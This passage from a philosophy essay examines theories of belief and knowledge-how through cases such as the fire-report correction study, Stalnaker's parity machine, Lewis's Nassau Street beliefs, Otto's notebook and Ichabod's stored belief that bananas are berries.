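This description can be tested because it would not fit every improvement H.M. could have made. If he had gained general information about the mirror, practice with the star should also have helped him trace a square. If practice helped him only with the star, it would be better to say that he had learned one particular sequence of movements.

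Ryle also separated skill from knowledge of facts because people learn skills gradually and can partly know how to do something, whereas he thought nobody could partly know a fact. Pavese replies that an answer to a question can have parts. If five people came to a party and someone knows that three of them came, she partly knows who came, even though she either knows or doesn't know each individual fact. Similarly, a learner might know part of an answer to the question of how to swim, or a worse answer than her teacher knows.

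This works well for a swimmer who has mastered the kick but not the breathing, but less well for a darts player who has thrown at the same spot for a year with the same grip, stance and release. Last year her darts landed within five centimetres of the spot, and this year they land within two. If she has learned to correct for a slight pull to the left, she has gained information that she can use in throwing. But suppose her darts were always centred on the right spot, and the only change is that her arm now varies less from one throw to the next. Then it is hard to name anything about throwing that is available to her now and wasn't before.

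An intellectualist can say that the darts player's knowledge is the same and only her arm has improved, as a runner's lungs improve with training. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept that skill involves more than knowing facts. Pavese would extend practical representation to cover the commands that the brain sends to the muscles, so that finer commands would count as a better answer to the question of how to throw. An anti-intellectualist will say that a steady arm is a large part of what we admire in someone who knows how to play darts. The availability account does not support this claim, because it explains how a person can have information available for throwing but not for talking, and this player may have the same information available for throwing as she had a year ago.

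## Does it still matter how or where the information is kept?

A theory about information arguably doesn't need to explain the darts player's steadier arm. A theory that considers only what information people can use would have a more serious problem if it couldn't explain why they act as they do. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum raise roughly this objection. They hold that cognitive science needs beliefs to be stored representations that cause behaviour, so a description of what someone would do in each situation leaves out the cause.

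### A fire without gas cylinders

Bendaña and Mandelbaum assume that beliefs are stored representations, and they use experiments to work out how people organise them. In one, which the psychologists Johnson and Seifert published in 1994, people read thirteen invented reports about a warehouse fire, one at a time. The fifth report said there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began. The next report withdrew this and said the room had contained neither. After ten minutes on another task, the readers answered questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly and what might have caused the toxic fumes.

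Ninety per cent of those who had read the correction still mentioned the paint or the gas. One blamed the fumes on "burning paint", and another attributed the fire's intensity to "the pressurized cylinders". More than 90 per cent of these readers recalled the correction accurately when the experimenters asked about corrections, so they hadn't just missed it.

If all of a person's beliefs formed a single web that adjusted whenever one changed, accepting the correction should have removed the paint and gas from everything else the readers thought about the fire. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the readers instead stored the information about the paint and gas with what they had learned about the fire's causes, and the correction somewhere else, so which store they drew on depended on whether they were asked about causes or corrections.

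Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the readers believed both reports. This is debatable, because someone asked to explain toxic fumes may write "burning paint" without believing it if they have heard of nothing else in the building that would give off fumes. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum count a state as a belief if a person relies on it when drawing conclusions about what really happened, and many of the readers' conclusions did rely on the withdrawn report.

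An access table can easily describe these readers. The row for explaining the fire would list the information that there was paint and gas in the room, and the row for reporting corrections would list the information that there wasn't. Schwitzgebel could also say that the readers had some of the dispositions of people who believe the gas cylinders were there and lacked others. The experiment favours one theory of how people store beliefs over another, so someone who doubts that beliefs are stored items at all can accept the results.

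A theory of storage is more useful when it explains something that no one would expect from a list of past answers. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a 2008 experiment in which Hupbach and colleagues had people memorise twenty everyday objects in a basket. Later, some of these people returned to the same room and said what they remembered of the first session, just before memorising a second set of objects laid out on a table. When they finally tried to list the objects from the basket, they included many from the table, but they didn't include basket objects when listing those from the table. Others, who memorised the second set in a new room with a new experimenter and no reminder, mixed up the sets less often, and about equally in both directions.

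Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that people open a new store in new surroundings. They suggest that the reminder reopened the old store, so the objects from the table were added to those from the basket. This explains why the list for the basket grew. It is less clear why the list for the table had no mistakes if both sets were in the same store.

A theorist could add these mistakes to an access table once someone had observed them, but the table would have given her no reason to expect them to run in one direction. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to know. A neighbour who wonders what Jack will say at the door of 23-H needs only Jack's table, but a psychologist who wonders what a reminder will do to his memory has to make some guess about how it works.

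### A machine that runs out of time

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* accepts that access is what matters, but argues that we should explain limits on access by how a mind processes representations, not by dividing a person's beliefs into fragments.

Stalnaker described a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Given 1,571 and 1,591, the machine registers "odd" twice. These results imply that the sum is even, but nothing in the machine combines them, so nothing it does can depend on whether the sum is even.

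Now suppose an engineer adds a component that compares the two results and controls what the machine displays. The machine can then show whether the sum is even, but it displays the same thing for two odd numbers as for two even ones. One of its parts has the information that the first number is odd, but the wiring prevents the machine from acting on that information in any situation. A fragmented agent would act on it in some situations and not in others.

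Another machine in the paper tests whether one formula follows from another. It rewrites the first formula step by step using a rule of logic, and reports success if it reaches the second formula before its time runs out. Suppose the machine has time for three steps, and getting from formula A to formula B takes two steps, as does getting from B to C. The machine will report that B follows from A and that C follows from B. But getting from A to C takes four steps, so when asked whether C follows from A, it will stop without an answer.

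People often fail in the same way. Bjerring and Tang's objection to Elga and Rayo applies to anyone who has both shorter results in one row, because that row must then contain the longer one too. The machine avoids the objection because it works with a time limit and has no credences.

But the machine itself isn't a counterexample to access tables. It receives one pair of formulas at a time, so a theorist can give each pair its own row and leave the row for A and C blank.

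An example from David Lewis shows the difference between the two approaches more clearly. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were in fragments. One fragment contained the street's direction, another contained the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel.

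But if the street runs east to west and the railway is parallel to it, the railway doesn't run north to south. On Stalnaker's view and on Elga and Rayo's, a fragment contains everything that follows from its contents, and a person acts on each fragment in some situation. So there should be a situation in which Lewis treats the railway as not running north to south. He might agree when someone says it doesn't, or walk east or west to see more of the track. If he had instead never worked out this consequence, he might go north or south every time.

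Nobody knows what Lewis would have done, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise. A defender of fragments can also reply by dividing situations more finely. Suppose Lewis is standing on Nassau Street with a compass and wants to reach the railway. He walks north or south, because a line parallel to an east–west street must lie on one of those sides. He is then acting as if he believed that the railway ran east to west. If a passer-by asks him which way the trains go, he is in a new situation, and he says "north and south". A theorist can always save the fragments this way, but her table may then predict no more than the one for the man with the umbrella.

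The processing approach can't yet predict where Lewis would get stuck either. That would take an experimentally based description of how people draw inferences, including how much effort different rules of logic take. The paper mentions attempts at this, such as Cherniak's work on memory, but doesn't offer such a description. It also keeps something very like an access table, because it defines having access to information as being disposed, in a certain condition, to make a certain piece of behaviour depend on that information. But it drops the assumption that a row containing some information also contains all its consequences.

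### An address in a notebook

If quick use is all that matters, the information might not have to be in the person's head. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for this in 1998 with an example that Pedersen and Bjerring quote at length in *Extended knowledge overextended?*. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

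They list four features of Otto's case that support this claim, which Aizawa, in *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, quotes:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information in it without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

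Aizawa reads these as necessary conditions and objects to the third. His counterexample is Dotto, a normal man who distrusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always right. If people could remember only what they automatically accept, Dotto would have no memory for names. In the discussion that followed, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf suggested that Dotto remembers the names but doesn't believe them. This seems right, and it means that even a perfectly retrievable item in someone's head need not be a belief. Chalmers replied that he and Clark had offered the four features to explain why Otto was such a clear case, not as necessary conditions.

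### Does Lotte know the history of England?

If a notebook can contain Otto's beliefs, a phone can presumably contain its owner's. In *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge*, Wikforss (2014) imagines downloading and accepting everything there is to know about the Icelandic fishing industry. She asks whether she would then believe that exports of marine products came to 252 billion krónur in 2011. She also discusses Katalin Farkas's example of Lotte, who downloads a thirty-seven-volume history of Europe, with a quick search function, from a source she trusts completely. Lotte can answer any question about English history in moments, but it is hard to accept that she has become an expert on it.

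Lotte hasn't read most of the thirty-seven volumes, so most of their contents lack the fourth feature of Otto's case, past acceptance. But Clark and Chalmers doubted that past acceptance was necessary for belief, because people may pick up beliefs without being conscious of it. People also seem to believe countless easy consequences that they have never considered, as the argument from number suggests.

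Pedersen and Bjerring describe someone who has all four features. Lone spends a month copying facts from reliable websites into a document on her phone, consciously accepting each one. The document contains every Super Bowl winner, the first 10,000 entries in the 17 times table, and the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the Korean won for the past twenty years. She consults it all the time and trusts it. If Otto believes what is in his notebook, Lone seems to believe everything in her document, and if a true belief from a reliable source is knowledge, she also knows it.

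Wikforss proposes a stricter test, on which information counts as a belief only if it responds to evidence and interacts directly with the person's other beliefs and desires. Inga wants to visit the museum, believes that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto also wants to visit the museum, but he doesn't remember where it is and wants to find out. He believes that his notebook has the address, looks it up, and trusts what he reads. The address can combine with his wish to see the exhibition only after he has taken these steps.

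Clark had replied to this kind of objection that we could describe Inga in the same roundabout way, by saying that she believes only that the address is in her memory and then consults it. Wikforss answers that this description would deny Inga the belief about the museum that everyone agrees she has. Chalmers later granted that the objection has some force. If someone asks why Otto reached for his notebook, the natural answer is that he didn't know where the museum was.

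The museum once moved temporarily to Queens. When Inga hears about the move, she stops believing that the museum is on 53rd Street or in Manhattan. The old address stays in Otto's notebook until he crosses it out.

But people don't always revise their own memories to fit new evidence. The readers of the fire reports accepted the correction but still used the paint to explain the fumes. Wikforss allows for such cases and attributes them to familiar failings such as distraction and self-deception. She thinks even a belief someone keeps apart from the rest responds to some evidence and leads to some further conclusions. The notebook entry does neither until Otto reads it. That is a real difference, but it is hard to see which familiar failing would explain the mistake of readers who could repeat the correction accurately.

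Pedersen and Bjerring object that the test excludes only today's devices. They consider an implant, which the philosopher Michael Lynch calls "neuromedia", that would let people retrieve information from the internet just by thinking. If such a device worked closely enough with the rest of the brain, it could pass Wikforss's test, and Lone would again know everything in her document. Wikforss had already accepted that some future device might pass. Her test concerns how information interacts with the rest of a person's mind, so it does not require the information to be stored inside the skull.

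Lotte can also use her information in fewer situations than a historian can. If both watch a film in which Henry VIII eats a plate of potatoes, the historian laughs, because potatoes reached England only after his death. Lotte's thirty-seven volumes may contain this fact, but it doesn't occur to her to look. In her access table, the fact appears in the row for being asked when potatoes came to England, and in few others. The historian can also use it when watching films, reading old menus or hearing someone else get it wrong. So the example counts against judging what people believe by how fast they can answer questions, but not against judging it by everything they can use the information for.

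### Ichabod at noon

Storage may also matter to whether a belief is *justified*, which means roughly that the person has good enough grounds for it. People think about very few of their beliefs at once, and we normally assume that many of the others are justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* calls the difficulty of explaining how they can be justified "the problem of stored beliefs".

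Frise takes his main example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Years ago, Ichabod learned some fact on excellent evidence, say that bananas are berries. He has since forgotten all the evidence and found no more, but he still affirms the fact without hesitation whenever the subject comes up. At noon today he isn't thinking about bananas. His belief still seems justified, but it is hard to say what justifies it.

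The example is awkward for *internalists*, who hold that only what is in a person's mind can justify her beliefs. At noon, Ichabod has no evidence about bananas and isn't having any experience of remembering. *Externalists* can appeal to facts outside the mind, and some say Ichabod's belief is justified because memory is a reliable process.

Some internalists reply that believing something gives a person a reason to go on believing it, as long as nothing counts against it. Frise (2016), in *Internalism and the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, tests this reply with the example of Desi, who believes in fairies. Her trustworthy brother told her that they exist, which gives her a good reason to believe in them, but she believes in them because she wants them to be real. She believed in them a moment ago and knows of nothing that counts against the belief, so the reply implies that it is justified,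 even though it rests on a wish.

Frise also imagines a demon creating a man, Vic, at noon, with a mind exactly like that of Ric, an ordinary man with many reasonable beliefs. Internalists have to say that Vic has as much justification as Ric. But Vic believed nothing before noon, so his justification at noon can't come from having already held his beliefs.

Other internalists appeal to Ichabod's disposition to remember. If someone mentioned bananas, he would seem to recall that they are berries, and perhaps that disposition is enough. Critics ask why being disposed to receive evidence should count as having it.

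### More like a factory

In his later paper, Frise questions whether Ichabod has a stored belief at all. He reports that psychologists almost universally reject the warehouse model of memory, and he describes memory as "somewhat like a storehouse, but more like a factory". When people take something in, they keep the gist, lose most of the detail and merge what remains with what they already know. The information changes again as it settles into long-term memory. What they later recall depends partly on how the question is worded and what they have been thinking about.

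Suppose that believing something requires a mental representation with that content. Frise argues that memory usually holds only fragments, from which people build the content when they need it. Ichabod can use his memory to represent bananas as berries, but that doesn't mean he represents them that way at noon.

Frise also argues that even an intact representation would not be stored as a belief. A woman may have a memory of beer in her fridge because she saw it there or because she imagined it. According to Frise, memory doesn't record which. When the memory comes back, she judges its origin from clues such as how detailed it is, and she believes there is beer in the fridge only if she feels confident enough. The fact that she might accept the memory when it comes back doesn't mean she believed it all along. People sometimes mistake what they imagined for what they saw, so by that standard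 she would believe everything she had ever imagined.

If belief requires a stored representation, then at noon Ichabod has no belief about bananas, so there is no belief to justify. If belief is a pattern of dispositions, he does have the belief, and Frise thinks some of the same dispositions can justify it, including his readiness to have a supporting memory whenever bananas come up. These dispositions are part of his mind, so internalists can appeal to them. Frise doesn't choose between the two theories of belief.

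Bendaña and Mandelbaum use memory research from cognitive science to argue that people store contradictory beliefs in separate places. But if Frise is right, the people who read about the fire had stored neither belief, and formed one or the other when asked a question.

The evidence may not cover all the beliefs Frise needs it to, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for construction is clearest for memories of events in one's own life, and the belief that bananas are berries is not such a memory. Frise allows that some well-memorised facts may survive unchanged, but he thinks it would be odd if those were the only beliefs people stored. Defenders of a stored core might not find it odd, since they already think people store far fewer beliefs than they have. And when the woman from the school reunion finally remembers the name "Martin", something in her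 memory must have determined that it was Martin and not Michael, even if she had to reconstruct the name from it.

Frise also offers a substitute for stored beliefs. In a derivative sense, a person believes something she isn't thinking about if she is disposed to believe it, is disposed to think that she believed it before, and isn't disposed to think that her latest view of the matter was different. Ichabod meets these conditions, but a train passenger who has just woken up and not yet opened his eyes doesn't. He would believe there was a lake outside as soon as he looked, but it wouldn't seem to him that he had believed it already.

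A woman who has never come across the number 232,345,456 presumably fails the test too. She would see at once that it is even, but she wouldn't think she had already held an opinion about it. But if someone asked her whether wild zebras wear overcoats, she might well feel that she had always believed they don't. She would then pass, even though she had stored neither fact.
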